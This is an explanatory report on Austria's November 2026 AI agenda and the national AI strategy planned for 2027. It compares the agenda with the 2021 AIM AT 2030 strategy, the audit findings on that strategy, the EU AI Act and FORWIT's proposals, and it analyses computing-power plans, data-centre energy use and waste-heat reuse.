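# Austria's AI agenda of November 2026 and the national AI strategy due in 2027

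## Austrian AI policy before the agenda, 2021 to summer 2026

On 19 November 2026 Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, presented an AI agenda with three goals and 15 fields of action. The Federal Chancellery published it as a draft for discussion under the title "Kipppunkt" (tipping point, a pun on KI, the German abbreviation for AI). A public consultation on the draft is to lead to a national AI strategy in the first half of 2027 (Bundeskanzleramt, *KI-Agenda*, 2026).

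An earlier coalition adopted Austria's existing national AI strategy, Artificial Intelligence Mission Austria 2030 (AIM AT 2030), in September 2021, about fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The country's auditors later documented its weaknesses in detail, which makes it the obvious point of comparison for its replacement.

### Who decides

The Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt), the head of government's own department, has held the digital portfolio only since May 2024. The Rechnungshof, Austria's court of audit, which reports to parliament, traced the portfolio's moves between ministries in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025). Digitalisation became a portfolio of its own in 2018, in what was then the ministry for digital and economic affairs. It moved to the finance ministry in 2022 and then to the Chancellery, and the officials who write Austria's AI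 strategies moved with it each time.

An Austrian chancellor chairs the government but cannot give orders to ministers, who run their departments on their own responsibility. Matters that concern the whole government go to the Council of Ministers, the regular cabinet meeting, which decides unanimously. State secretaries rank below ministers. The constitution assigns them to the chancellor or a minister, whom they assist and represent in parliament. As a state secretary, Pröll can prepare bills, run a consultation and negotiate with other departments, but he must follow the chancellor's instructions. He has no vote in the Council of Ministers and cannot instruct a minister, so an agenda from his office does not bind other ministries.

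This matters more than usual in a government of three parties. The conservative People's Party (ÖVP), the Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the liberal NEOS have governed together since March 2025 under Chancellor Christian Stocker, who, like Pröll, belongs to the ÖVP. The SPÖ took the ministries responsible for innovation and for culture and media, and NEOS took those responsible for education and foreign affairs. Much of any AI strategy falls into those four areas. Their joint government programme is a political agreement that no court can enforce.

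In 2021 two ministers, Margarete Schramböck (economy, BMDW, ÖVP) and Leonore Gewessler (climate, BMK, Greens), signed a four-page motion to the Council of Ministers. BMDW and BMK's *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) asked the government to "take note" of the AI strategy and to instruct the responsible ministers to carry out its measures, each in their own field. The strategy needed no further procedure to come into force. A law needs a majority in parliament, and only a law can impose duties on citizens or set up an authority with the power to fine them. Money comes from the federal budget, which parliament passes separately. A strategy may announce a new authority or a funding programme, but the announcement is a statement of intent until a bill or a budget line follows.

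### AIM AT 2030

The strategy took almost three years to write. In November 2018, brutkasten's *Bundesstrategie für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018) reported on a first paper by Schramböck and the then infrastructure minister, Norbert Hofer of the far-right FPÖ. They had planned to present the finished strategy in the summer of 2019. Some 160 experts worked on it that year in 14 workshops, but the coalition of ÖVP and FPÖ collapsed in May, and the Council of Ministers received only a summary of interim results in October. A new coalition of ÖVP and Greens resumed the work in the spring of 2020. Schramböck and Gewessler presented the result in late August 2021, and their motion to the Council of Ministers is dated 14 September.

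The strategy itself, BMK's *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), has three aims:

- a broad use of AI for the common good, on the basis of fundamental rights and European values
- a position for Austria as an internationally recognised place for AI research and innovation
- the competitiveness of Austrian technology and business

Oddly, the motion that accompanied it lists six, with climate protection and worldwide standards as aims of their own.

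The strategy sets out 64 measures in 13 fields of action under its aims. Of these measures, 21 concern "trustworthy AI" (ethics, law, work, technical standards, security, public dialogue) and 43 concern an "AI ecosystem" (data, research, infrastructure, education, business, finance, public administration). Education and training account for 14. An annex adds 27 measures for sectors such as farming, energy and health.

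Only a few of the 64 measures are concrete. In 17, the government undertook, wholly or in part, to examine or evaluate something: test environments with relaxed rules, an ombuds office for AI, endowed professorships, an observatory for AI's effects on work, a funding programme devoted to AI. In many others, it promised only to "support" or "drive forward" something. The concrete measures include plans to make basic digital education a compulsory subject for 10- to 14-year-olds, with at least four weekly hours across the school years, and a commitment to demand trustworthy AI when public bodies buy AI products. Both ministers also laid down the principle that machines in the administration may support decisions that directly affect people, but people must make them.

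The strategy's funding figures mostly cover past spending. BMK put federal funding for AI between 2012 and 2020 at about 910 million euros, paid out through the research promotion agency FFG. Current funding consisted of a call for climate-related AI projects worth 7 million euros and a further 4 million for companies, with a ceiling of 200,000 euros per project. The strategy does not assign a sum to any of its 64 measures. The press noticed this at once, and APA-Science, in *"Menschzentrierte" KI-Strategie ohne Finanzierungspfad* (a "human-centred" AI strategy without a funding path), compared the strategy with Germany's of 2018, which provided for three billion euros and around 100 new professorships by 2025. The two ministers pointed to existing programmes and to a planned technical university in Upper Austria.

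In 2022 and 2023, three public agencies offered new grants for basic research, applied research and start-ups under the label "AI Mission Austria". The money came from the Fonds Zukunft Österreich, a national fund for the future. The entry *AI Mission Austria 2030* (2025) in the OECD's policy database mentions no later rounds.

The strategy also started from an uncertain estimate of how many Austrian companies used AI. BMK cited a European Commission study of 2020 in which 51 per cent already used at least one kind. *Zukunftsthema Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)*, by the Economic Chamber (WKO), instead cited the national statistics office, which found that almost one company in ten used AI in 2021. The surveys differ, so neither figure disproves the other, but the gap is large enough to change how a government plans.

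### What the auditors found

The Rechnungshof examined the use of AI in the federal administration between March and June 2024 and published its report a year later. It visited four ministries and the federal computing centre, and looked mainly at the years 2021 to 2023. It found that the strategy's measures were mostly general and abstract. The government had not settled which ministry was responsible for which measure, either in the text or soon after its adoption, and this hindered efficient implementation. The strategy did not link its measures to a budget, although the European Commission had asked member states in 2018 to do so. The nine federal provinces had no part in it. The Rechnungshof also found that three years on, with generative AI in general use, the strategy was out of date.

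The effects of the missing assignments showed when the auditors asked the four ministries which measures they considered their own. The finance ministry named none, yet it reported 26 of the 35 AI applications and projects that the auditors counted in June 2024, including nine of the 13 in regular operation. The ministry for culture and the civil service could name only one project, which it had begun under a different plan. The administration was adopting AI largely without reference to the strategy meant to guide it. Common safeguards had not become established either. Of 20 written descriptions that covered the 35 applications and projects, one contained a written risk classification specific to AI, and none mentioned certification or standards for AI.

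The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* gives a much more positive figure, taken from the strategy's own website: the government had implemented 55 of the 64 measures by 2024. The two findings can be reconciled, because some measures only oblige a ministry to examine an idea or promote a dialogue, and the ministry can mark these as implemented once it has held a meeting. The count records the government's activity, as reported by the government itself. It is weak evidence of whether Austrian AI research, business or administration changed as a result, and nobody could have measured that anyway because the original strategy set no targets.

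The ministries had meanwhile seen the problem themselves. They had set up a working group, the AI Policy Forum, to coordinate the strategy, and in October 2023 they began an implementation plan in which every ministry was to define at least one flagship project. They were still working on it at the end of June 2024. The finished document, BMK's *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz Umsetzungsplan 2024* (2024), sorts its measures into four groups (research and business, education, administration, governance) and has a chapter on monitoring and measuring success. Some of the projects were tangible but only loosely connected to AI, such as extending Open Austria, a joint office of the foreign ministry and the Economic Chamber in San Francisco, to Washington and Boston.

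### A strategy from before ChatGPT

AIM AT 2030 described AI fairly for 2021, when the term mostly meant systems for a single task. In a passage meant to calm public fears, BMK wrote that the great majority of systems worked in very narrow niches, with a clear benefit and no recognisable side effects. It suggested new research programmes in machine learning, expert systems, autonomous robots and computer vision.

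Within two years it no longer was. None of the 64 measures deals with general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots that one company trains and millions of people use for almost anything. The chapters on schools treat AI as a subject for lessons and as a teaching aid that still had to be developed and tested. They do not cover pupils who have a free chatbot on their phones. The ministries wanted to expand high-performance computing and to check whether a local, energy-efficient cluster of graphics processors near a university would be useful. Computing power comes first among the 15 fields of action in the 2026 agenda.

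Parts of the strategy remained relevant. It warned of deepfakes and automated disinformation, called for labels on AI systems, and aimed to make Austria less dependent on "global monopolies". The strategy also described itself as "agile" and promised regular new versions. Work on the first update began two years after adoption and produced a list of projects under the old aims.

### The EU AI Act

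While Austria was revising its plans, the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state without a national law to transpose it. Its requirements are stricter for systems that pose greater risks. It bans a few practices, such as the manipulation of people and certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems, for instance in recruitment, education or policing, require risk management, documentation and human oversight. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and artificial images must be labelled. Low-risk systems such as spam filters are exempt from special duties, while makers of general-purpose models have separate obligations. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The 2024 timetable set August 2026 for transparency duties and most high-risk uses,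 and August 2027 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as the consultant Januschewsky (2026) notes in *KI-Strategie Österreich*. The European Commission and the member states share enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while each state had until August 2025 to lay down penalties and name at least one market surveillance authority to check AI systems and pursue breaches. Austria missed the deadline for naming an authority.

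A 2024 law created an advisory board of experts and the AI Service Desk at the broadcasting and telecoms regulator RTR. The desk informs companies and citizens but has no enforcement powers.

### The coalition's first sixteen months

The government of ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS inherited a strategy that the auditors considered outdated and a European law for which it had to set up authorities. In June 2025, the Rechnungshof recommended that the Chancellery plan from the start how the future authorities would work together, and develop a standard procedure for AI projects in the administration. It also recommended that several ministries write binding rules for staff who use AI at work, including rules on labelling, which none of them had. In February 2025, shortly before the coalition took office, the Chancellery had already said in its reply to the draft report that its planning would take the authorities'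 cooperation into account.

In November 2025, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der österreichischen Verwaltung*, by a Chancellery official (Denner, 2025), still presented AIM AT 2030 as Austria's AI strategy, alongside the implementation plan, a data strategy and a project to label the state's own use of AI. The next larger document, the Bundeskanzleramt's *AI Skills Austria* (2026), was a 78-page action plan dated 2 July 2026 that dealt only with AI skills in the population. It covered the field in which the 2021 strategy had the most measures and left the other twelve fields unchanged.

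## From the commission in September 2026 to the speech of 19 November

### The chancellor's commission

On 14 September 2026 Chancellor Christian Stocker commissioned Pröll to write a new AI strategy to replace AIM AT 2030. The date comes from a press release the opposition Greens issued that day (Grüne, 2026). The *Kronen Zeitung*, Austria's biggest tabloid, reported the story that morning. Frings (2026), in *Kanzler stampft alte „KI-Mission“ Österreichs ein*, noted that the chancellor was scrapping the old "AI mission" more than three years before its end.

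The commission seems to have contained little beyond the order to replace the old strategy. The Greens' digital spokesman, Süleyman Zorba, complained that it lacked a timetable, operational details and a budget, although the 2021 strategy, which his party had co-written, had no budget either. Two months later, in November, Januschewsky went through the agenda and the Chancellery's press release and still found no budget figure. By then there was a target date, the first half of 2027.

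Zorba also wanted the new strategy to have power companies, banks, hospitals and public authorities rehearse attacks by autonomous AI agents, much as they rehearse blackouts, and to require them to report incidents involving such agents. He asked for a binding timetable and clear responsibilities, and wanted the government to involve parliament before it presented any results.

Experts had been asking for a revision since at least 2024, when FORWIT, the council that advises the government on research, science, innovation and technology, joined the government's AI advisory board in recommending a complete overhaul of AIM AT 2030. The chairmen of the two bodies, Thomas Henzinger and Horst Bischof, repeated the demand around the time the present coalition took office. In FORWIT's *AI Factory Austria*, they wrote that Austria urgently needed an updated and comprehensive national AI agenda.

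Pröll also worked on other AI matters in the first weeks after the commission. On 26 September he announced that the federal administration was building AI into its electronic filing system, with a rollout by the end of the year (APA-OTS, *Pröll*, 2026). Two days later he gave an interview about the planned strategy to the tabloid *Heute*, which published it as *KI außer Kontrolle?* (2026) with a headline saying that he favoured rules like those for nuclear weapons.

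### FORWIT's "AI Agenda Austria"

The most substantial outside contribution was FORWIT's policy brief of 9 October. FORWIT's working group on AI had existed since September 2025, a year before Stocker's commission, and was to run until the end of 2026. According to FORWIT's page for the group, *AI Agenda Austria*, its job was to bring science, administration, business and politics into regular contact. Six members signed the brief: Bischof, Henzinger, Georg Kopetz, Andreas Kugi, Helga Nowotny and the group's head, Johanna Pirker. They welcomed the government's decision to write a new strategy and offered the brief as input for it.

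The group argued in FORWIT's *AI Agenda Austria* (2026) that Austria still underestimated how much and how quickly AI was changing society and the economy. Pirker said that the leading positions of the coming decades were being decided now, so Austria had to settle quickly which position it wanted and how to secure its own and Europe's sovereignty. The group urged the government to act faster and with more determination.

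It made three main recommendations:

- a society that can handle AI competently, through AI skills at every level of education
- a productive and technologically strong European economy that keeps its sovereignty, which Austria could support by attracting research and development departments of global AI companies
- a renewal of public administration through AI, so that it becomes a model for others

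The group also put forward the idea of Austria as a "Trusted AI Jurisdiction", meaning a business location with mature, binding rules and a certification system, which together ensure that people develop and use AI lawfully, ethically and in a technically robust way. FORWIT treats regulation as something that could set the country apart internationally, whereas most Austrian debates about competitiveness treat it as a cost. A certificate has commercial value only if customers elsewhere trust it, and that trust depends on a competent authority or testing body behind it. Because the EU AI Act already sets most of the binding rules for all member states, Austria could stand out mainly by applying them faster and more reliably than its neighbours.

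The group also credited the government with some progress. The industrial strategy now listed AI as a key technology, AI was entering school lessons, and the government had held a "KI-Konklave", a two-day meeting in Tulln in March 2026. The meeting's paper, Digital Austria's *Ergebnispapier des KI-Konklaves 2026* (2026), dealt with AI in the federal administration. Henzinger's main worry was the ability to turn the new strategy quickly into research, products and public benefit, which he thought would matter more than the strategy's quality.

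### The speech in the National Library

Pröll presented the agenda on the evening of 19 November, 66 days after the commission. Heute's *Pröll lädt zu Zukunfts-Event* (2026) had announced a keynote speech in the Prunksaal, the baroque state hall of the Austrian National Library in Vienna. News.at's *Pröll will Umgang mit KI in die Verfassung schreiben* (2026) reported that close to 300 guests from politics, business, science and religion came. Stocker attended, as did the former chancellor Sebastian Kurz. Heute's *Gleich drei Kanzler müssen sich bei Pröll warm anziehen* (2026) also listed another former chancellor, Alexander Schallenberg, and the economy minister, Wolfgang Hattmannsdorfer, and reported that Kurz praised the plans. All four belong to the ÖVP, Pröll's party.

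In the press release of the same evening, APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026), Pröll put five proposals at the top:

- a European Community for Computing Power, in which states would pool and jointly fund computing capacity
- European ownership of TikTok's European business
- an international AI centre in Vienna under the roof of the United Nations
- an Austrian mission for Physical AI, meaning AI built into machines, vehicles, factories and energy systems
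- a new state goal in the constitution, that technological progress must serve people

These five dominated the coverage. Austria cannot deliver the first three without other governments or the UN, a weakness that Januschewsky pointed out the next day, and the fifth requires a change to the constitution. Only the mission for Physical AI is largely within the government's control. The full agenda is broader than the speech and in places more ordinary. It has fields on data, on the use of AI in existing companies and on public administration, where the government has more room to act alone.

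### A political discussion draft

The Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt) labelled the document a "politischer Diskussionsentwurf", a political discussion draft. The label has no legal weight. A discussion draft does not go through the formal review, Council of Ministers decision and parliamentary vote that follow when an Austrian ministry publishes a draft bill, and the Chancellery can alter or drop any part of it. The Chancellery describes the agenda as the basis for a strategy and its measures as first examples, which do not form a finished programme.

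The Chancellery also wrote that consultation with ministries and the public was to begin with the presentation on 19 November. The other ministries may have seen parts of the text earlier, but the Chancellery released the draft as its own before formally consulting the ministries that would have to carry out much of it. In 2021, by contrast, two ministers, one from each coalition party, had brought a finished strategy to the Council of Ministers.

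The invitation to comment is open to citizens, companies, researchers, civil society, the federal level, the provinces and the municipalities. Including the provinces addresses one of the auditors' complaints about AIM AT 2030, that the nine provinces had no part in it. Parliament is not listed separately, although Zorba had asked the government to involve it before presenting results.

It is less clear who wrote the agenda. The Chancellery is listed as publisher, but neither its introduction to the agenda nor Pröll's account of the preparations in the press release names an author or adviser. Both state that the 15 fields are "abgestimmt" with experts, which can mean that the experts approved the fields or only that they discussed them. The word applies only to the fields, so the Chancellery does not claim expert backing for each measure. FORWIT's paper lists its six authors, and for the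 2021 strategy the government could at least point to its expert workshops. The lack of names became more awkward when Herbert Kickl, the leader of the FPÖ, accused Pröll of having used AI for the text. Heute's *Kickl wirft ihm KI-Einsatz vor* (2026) reported the accusation along with a rebuttal from Pröll's office.

### Three goals and 15 fields of action

The agenda's three goals are that Austria should remain able to act (*handlungsfähig*), prosperous (*wohlhabend*) and humane (*menschlich*) in the age of AI. The first goal covers reliable infrastructure, secure and usable data, a modern state and the ability to recognise technological risks in time. The second covers stronger companies, new technologies and skills for future jobs. In the third, the Chancellery includes freedom, self-determination, education and participation in society, and it wants to preserve human responsibility and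 judgement in fundamental questions.

The first goal, sovereignty, is the largest departure from AIM AT 2030, whose three goals did not include it. Under the Federal Chancellery's fairly modest definition, Austria should understand what it depends on, have a say over the essentials and be able to secure critical services even in difficult conditions, but it need not develop every technology alone. The Chancellery prefers European solutions where they can achieve more than national ones.

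It then argues that each goal depends on the others. A country without its own technological capacity will see its prosperity come under pressure, and a country without economic strength will lack the means to shape anything. This dependence is circular, because computing centres and research cost money, and the economy that has to earn the money increasingly needs them. The Chancellery justifies the humane goal differently, arguing that progress would lose its purpose in a less humane Austria. It does not claim that such a country would be poorer or weaker.

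The three sentences on how the goals fit together are a reasonable account of why a government should pursue all three, but they give no order of priority for when the goals conflict. Companies that train AI want as much data as possible, while artists want control over their works and citizens want control over their personal information. The agenda has one field for data as a "raw material" and another for the protection of creative work, and somebody will have to decide between them when the strategy becomes law or funding. Pröll's line in the speech that people remain the end and AI the means comes closest to setting a priority.

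The Chancellery explicitly assigns the first six fields to the first goal. The descriptions of the other two goals suggest that fields 7 to 11 belong to prosperity and fields 12 to 15 to humanity. Field 7, on AI skills, is the least clear, because the humanity goal includes education while the prosperity goal includes skills for the future world of work.

| Able to act | Prosperous | Humane |
|---|---|---|
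| 1. AI infrastructure and shared European computing power | 7. Making Austrians fit for AI | 12. Technology in the service of people |
| 2. Data as the raw material of the future | 8. AI transformation of the economy | 13. "Education of the heart" for children and young people |
| 3. Austria's security in the age of AI | 9. Industrial AI and intelligent machines | 14. More time for people |
| 4. Modernising the state through AI | 10. Helping AI companies grow, from idea to market | 15. Art, culture and media: protecting creative work |
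| 5. A resilient democracy that can defend itself | 11. Making it easier in Europe to found and expand companies | |
| 6. Austria's international role in AI | | |

### Existing initiatives, new proposals and open questions

The Bundeskanzleramt says in its introduction that the fields mix three kinds of measure. One kind is initiatives that already exist. In the speech, Pröll gave the example of an initiative Austria had already started with Germany to bring TikTok's European business into European hands. Another kind is new proposals, such as the European Community for Computing Power, for which Austria still has to find partner states.

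The remaining measures are "Prüfaufträge", instructions to examine whether and how something could work. The state goal is effectively one of these, although its headline does not present it that way. Pröll announced the principle, but lawyers have yet to examine the exact wording and legal effect, as Januschewsky noted from the agenda's text.

A single project can also combine all three. The government has already put the UN centre forward internationally, but according to APA-OTS its tasks, funding and institutional home still have to be settled with the foreign ministry and international partners. The kind of measure matters to readers who want to comment, because it is late to object to an existing programme, while an open question may still have several possible answers.

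AIM AT 2030 had a similar mixture, and the government could count some of its measures as implemented once it had examined an idea. The same could happen again unless the 2027 strategy states what each review should lead to. Januschewsky found no measurable targets in the agenda and no assigned responsibilities for the individual fields. AIM AT 2030 also lacked both. These gaps are easier to excuse in a discussion draft than in an adopted strategy, and there is still time to fill them.

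### What the agenda took up from FORWIT

The two documents give similar diagnoses. Like FORWIT, the Chancellery warns that countries that fail to make the necessary changes will become dependent on others, and it wants Austria to shape AI actively. How closely the documents match varies by recommendation.

The clearest agreement is on public administration. Field 4 corresponds to FORWIT's third recommendation, and Pröll went beyond new software when he said that the state and companies had to stop building AI into "the structures of yesterday". The government had been working on AI in the administration since at least the meeting in Tulln, which FORWIT had praised, so the agreement does not prove that FORWIT persuaded Pröll.

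The agenda follows FORWIT only partly on education. Field 7 aims to give the whole population AI skills, and Pröll plans more than 1,000 workshops by the end of 2027. But FORWIT wants AI skills at all levels of education, while Pröll wants primary schools without screens. According to News.at, he thinks children should learn basic skills themselves before using AI, as they do with pocket calculators. The strategy can include both positions only if primary schools teach about AI without devices.

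Both documents call for a stronger and more sovereign economy, and five of the 15 fields serve that aim, but the documents differ in emphasis. FORWIT gave the example of bringing research departments of global AI companies to Austria. None of the field titles mentions this. In his speech, Pröll said Austria would not copy Silicon Valley, and he emphasised the country's own strengths in industry, mechanical engineering, automation and energy, as well as its specialised smaller companies.

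No field is devoted to FORWIT's "Trusted AI Jurisdiction". Field 12 and the state goal share its concern that AI should serve people, but a constitutional principle is not a means of certifying products or inspecting companies. Pröll was also cautious about regulation. He said the UN centre was expressly not about new bans or additional rules, seven weeks after *Heute* had put the comparison with nuclear weapons in its headline. FORWIT's idea requires a state that can enforce binding rules on AI, and on the day of the speech Austria still had no market surveillance authority under the EU AI Act.

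## The agenda on computing power, data and the state

The first of the agenda's 15 fields concerns computing infrastructure. The Bundeskanzleramt defines sovereignty more narrowly here than in the agenda's general introduction. For strategically important uses, Austria and Europe should have enough computing capacity of their own, or capacity they can reliably share. They should also keep control over security, data and the terms of access.

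A site can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. An American-owned data centre in Upper Austria adds capacity within the country, but the company decides who may use it and at what price. A supercomputer abroad that several European governments own jointly could fit the definition better.

The Chancellery's definition of a sovereign centre does not require Europe to make its own chips. American companies design most advanced AI chips and factories in Taiwan produce them, so an export ban would prevent even a centre that meets the definition from replacing or adding machines, though its existing ones would keep running.

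### The European Community for Computing Power

Pröll's proposal for Europe, as the Chancellery described it through APA-OTS, has three parts. First, states would link part of their computing capacity. Each country would presumably keep its own machines and open a share of them to the others. This would require a common login, software that sends jobs to machines with free time, and a record of who has used how much. Second, the states would invest together, so a small country could own part of a machine it could not afford alone. The partners would need a formula for what each pays and how much computing time it gets in return. Third, they would back each other up by taking over a country's most important work if a power cut or cyberattack stopped its machines. Researchers and companies could use the shared resources too.

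Mutual backup is the hardest part to organise. Spare chips cost money while idle, and a country can only move its services abroad in an emergency if it has already copied the data and software there. Some crises, such as a chip embargo or a Europe-wide power shortage, would affect every member at once. A government would then have to turn away its own users to serve a neighbour's, and few would do so without a binding obligation.

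Pröll's model, the European Coal and Steel Community, had such obligations. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed its treaty in April 1951. Companies kept their mines and steelworks, but the governments transferred part of their power over both industries to a common High Authority, whose members took no instructions from any government. The table compares the Community with Pröll's proposal and with EuroHPC, the EU's existing supercomputing programme.

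| | Coal and Steel Community | EuroHPC | Community for Computing Power, as presented on 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty that six parliaments ratified | EU regulation | None named |
| Who decides | High Authority with binding powers, subject to a court | Board of the European Commission and participating states | None named |
| Money | Levy on coal and steel producers, loans | EU and national contributions | Joint investment, existing EU funds |
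| In a shortage | Treaty rules for sharing out coal and steel | AI factories can pass users on to one another | States back each other up |

The comparison fits Pröll's political aim better than the mechanism he has described so far. In 1951 the binding powers were the purpose, because France wanted to make sure German heavy industry could never again arm against it. Pröll also calls his plan a way to renew Europe's promise of peace, but its practical purposes are scale and insurance. The International Energy Agency is a closer precedent for the insurance. Its members, including Austria, have had to hold emergency oil stocks since the 1970s and have rules for sharing oil in a crisis. Computing time cannot be stored, so the equivalent of an oil reserve would be a fixed share of capacity that each state keeps free or can clear at short notice.

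Much of the rest already exists. Through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU and participating states buy supercomputers together. Since 2024 it has also supported "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with advice and training for its users. According to EuroHPC JU's *Austria*, the planned Austrian AI factory is to give public institutions, academics, start-ups and smaller companies from participating states without an AI factory free and equal access to its basic services. When it is full, it is to refer users to other AI factories.

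Linked machines and joint investment are therefore not new, and passing users on is a weak form of backup. The Chancellery wants the new community to build on these structures without duplicating them. This is sensible, but it leaves the community with a fairly small task of its own, probably a guarantee between governments in case a state's own systems fail.

### The failed bid for a gigafactory

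The next level up in the EU's plans is the AI gigafactory, a site with about 100,000 advanced chips. Vienna wanted one, and Chancellor Stocker, the innovation minister Peter Hanke and Vienna's mayor Michael Ludwig signed a letter of intent. Bratislava, Budapest and Ljubljana supported the bid. *Aus für AI-Gigafactory in Wien* (Preusser, 2026) reported that the bid ended in the summer, three and a half months before Pröll's speech.

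Vienna's deputy mayor, Barbara Novak, gave two reasons. The European Commission's final call had shifted the emphasis from constructing sites to having public bodies buy computing power long term. The new model also relied on member states that had already committed money to such purchases, and Austria was not among them. Novak was responsible for the failed project and had an interest in blaming others, but her party, the SPÖ, is also part of the federal government, so she was not simply attacking an opponent.

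If her account is right, Austria stayed out of a joint European purchase of computing power shortly before it proposed a European community to invest in computing power. It may have had good reasons, since a long-term commitment to buy is risky when chips age quickly and prices are hard to predict. But any joint investment under Pröll's plan would carry the same risk, and potential partners are likely to ask why Austria would accept it now.

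No partner state had joined when Pröll presented the idea, and Januschewsky found none named in the agenda. The neighbours whose capitals supported Vienna's bid are obvious candidates, although backing a site in Vienna commits a country to much less than sharing its own computers.

### What Austria can compute with today

Austria's main public supercomputer for AI, MUSICA (Multi-Site Computer Austria), began operating in Vienna, Linz and Tyrol in July 2026, according to futurezone's *Neuer Supercomputer in Wien, Linz und Tirol gestartet* (2026). It cost 36 million euros and ranks among the world's 100 fastest systems, as Krone's *„Supercomputer“ um 36 Mio. Euro startet in Linz* (2026) reported. Spider's Web's *Odpalono bestię z 1088 chipami. To nie komputer, to fabryka obliczeń* (2026) listed universities, companies and public administration as users and put the number of AI chips at 1,088.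 That is about one per cent of the number planned for a single gigafactory.

A second supercomputer is to follow with the AI factory AI:AT. The publicly owned Advanced Computing Austria and the research institute AIT lead a consortium that includes six universities, the research institute ISTA and the Academy of Sciences. The factory is to help companies, public bodies and researchers train and adapt models, with biotechnology, manufacturing and health among its main sectors. EuroHPC JU does not yet give a start date for the factory's services.

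Smaller projects serve particular fields. News.at's *Geistes- und Kulturwissenschaften bekommen KI-Supercomputer-Infrastruktur* (2026) reported that nine universities and research institutions, led by the University of Graz, launched a shared AI supercomputing system for the humanities and arts in October 2026. The system will help scholars analyse large collections such as historical newspapers.

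Private companies are building on a much larger scale. Google broke ground in April 2026 on its first Austrian data centre, in Kronstorf in Upper Austria, and applied to extend it in July. According to MeinBezirk's *Debatte um UVP-Novelle* (2026), the full site could use up to 4.4 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, almost a third of what the whole province consumed in 2024. The environmental group GLOBAL 2000 calculates that the large projects under way in Austria will have a combined connected load of about 1,000 megawatts once complete. The Nvidia H100 chips in MUSICA, the public machine, draw up to 700 watts each, or about 0.76 megawatts in total. Even with cooling and other equipment, MUSICA probably needs little more than a thousandth of the power the private projects could draw.

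Little of this private capacity would count as sovereign under the Chancellery's definition. GLOBAL 2000's *Rechenzentren-Ausbau in Österreich* (2026), published two days before Pröll's speech, likewise points out that most of the projects belong to American companies such as Google and Microsoft, and that a data centre on Austrian soil is not automatically Austrian infrastructure. The group also calculated that if half the population sent 25 chatbot queries a day, the queries would use just under 10 megawatts, or about one per cent of the planned load.

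That comparison is weaker than the point about ownership. It assumes about two watt-hours per query and covers only private chats, leaving out companies, hospitals, AI agents that work for hours on one task, and the ordinary storage and software that run in the same buildings. It also compares average demand with the connections' maximum load. The calculation does show that Austrians' private use of chatbots cannot explain projects of this size.

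### "Small, green, decentralised"

For Austria itself, Pröll proposes a data-centre roadmap under the motto "klein, grün, dezentral" (small, green, decentralised). Several regional sites would run on renewable energy and work together like one large virtual data centre. Their waste heat would warm a nearby school or other buildings in the municipality. The basic idea is plausible, since MUSICA is already spread over three places, but how well it works depends on the computing tasks.

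Data centres far from their users are well suited to answering chatbot queries. Each query is a small amount of text, and any site with a copy of the model can answer it. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so 500 kilometres of cable add a round-trip delay of roughly five milliseconds. Users would not notice this because they already wait a second or more for an answer. If one site fails or runs short of power, software can send the next query to another. Distant sites are also suitable for separate research calculations and for adapting a smaller model to a company's data, as long as each job fits into one building.

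Training a large model is different, because thousands of chips work on the same model and have to exchange results after every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, one full set of corrections at two bytes each comes to 140 gigabytes. A line between two cities that carries 100 gigabits a second needs about 11 seconds to move it, while the links between chips inside a server need less than one. Training takes many thousands of steps, so chips split between two cities would spend much of the time waiting for data.

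Engineers can reduce the problem with DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results with the others. This greatly reduces the traffic, but it makes training more complicated, and every site still needs enough chips to hold and train the model. A network of small centres could run AI quite well for Austrian hospitals, offices and factories, but it would be a poor substitute for a gigafactory for training the largest models. The national roadmap and the European community would therefore have to do different jobs.

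#### How much heat a school could use

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat. A small site that draws one megawatt all year produces about 8,760 megawatt-hours of heat. If the operator can capture two thirds of that, or about 5,800 megawatt-hours, the site could in theory heat almost twelve schools with 5,000 square metres of floor space each. This assumes a fairly typical demand of 100 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year, or 500 megawatt-hours per school.

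This result does not account for timing. The site produces heat evenly throughout the year, but the school needs none in July and perhaps 300 kilowatts on a cold January morning. The site can then deliver about 670 kilowatts, enough for two schools. The heat is often too cool for old radiators, so the operator needs a heat pump. A pump that delivers four units of heat per unit of electricity would raise the output to about 890 kilowatts, almost enough for three schools, and would draw another 220 kilowatts from the grid. By this estimate, "the school next door" is about the right customer for a site the size of one of MUSICA's three locations. In summer the heat would still go to waste unless a swimming pool, a hospital or a district heating network could take it.

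The same arithmetic explains why Pröll prefers small sites. Google's 4.4 terawatt-hours a year correspond to an average draw of about 500 megawatts. Two thirds of that, recovered as heat, would be far more than a rural municipality like Kronstorf could use, and pipes to larger towns are expensive. However, replacing Kronstorf would take about 500 one-megawatt sites, each with its own grid connection, security and maintenance, so the roadmap can realistically only complement the large private centres.

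GLOBAL 2000 doubts that waste heat will matter much. It points to Ireland, where data centres consume almost 20 per cent of the country's electricity and only one of more than 100 uses its waste heat. Ireland has hardly any district heating networks, but they are common in Austrian towns. Wien Energie, Vienna's municipal utility, already heats a hospital in Floridsdorf with heat from a neighbouring data centre, and the city had planned something similar for the gigafactory. The Irish figure still suggests that operators will not connect their centres to heating networks unless somebody requires it or pays for it.

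#### Electricity and permits

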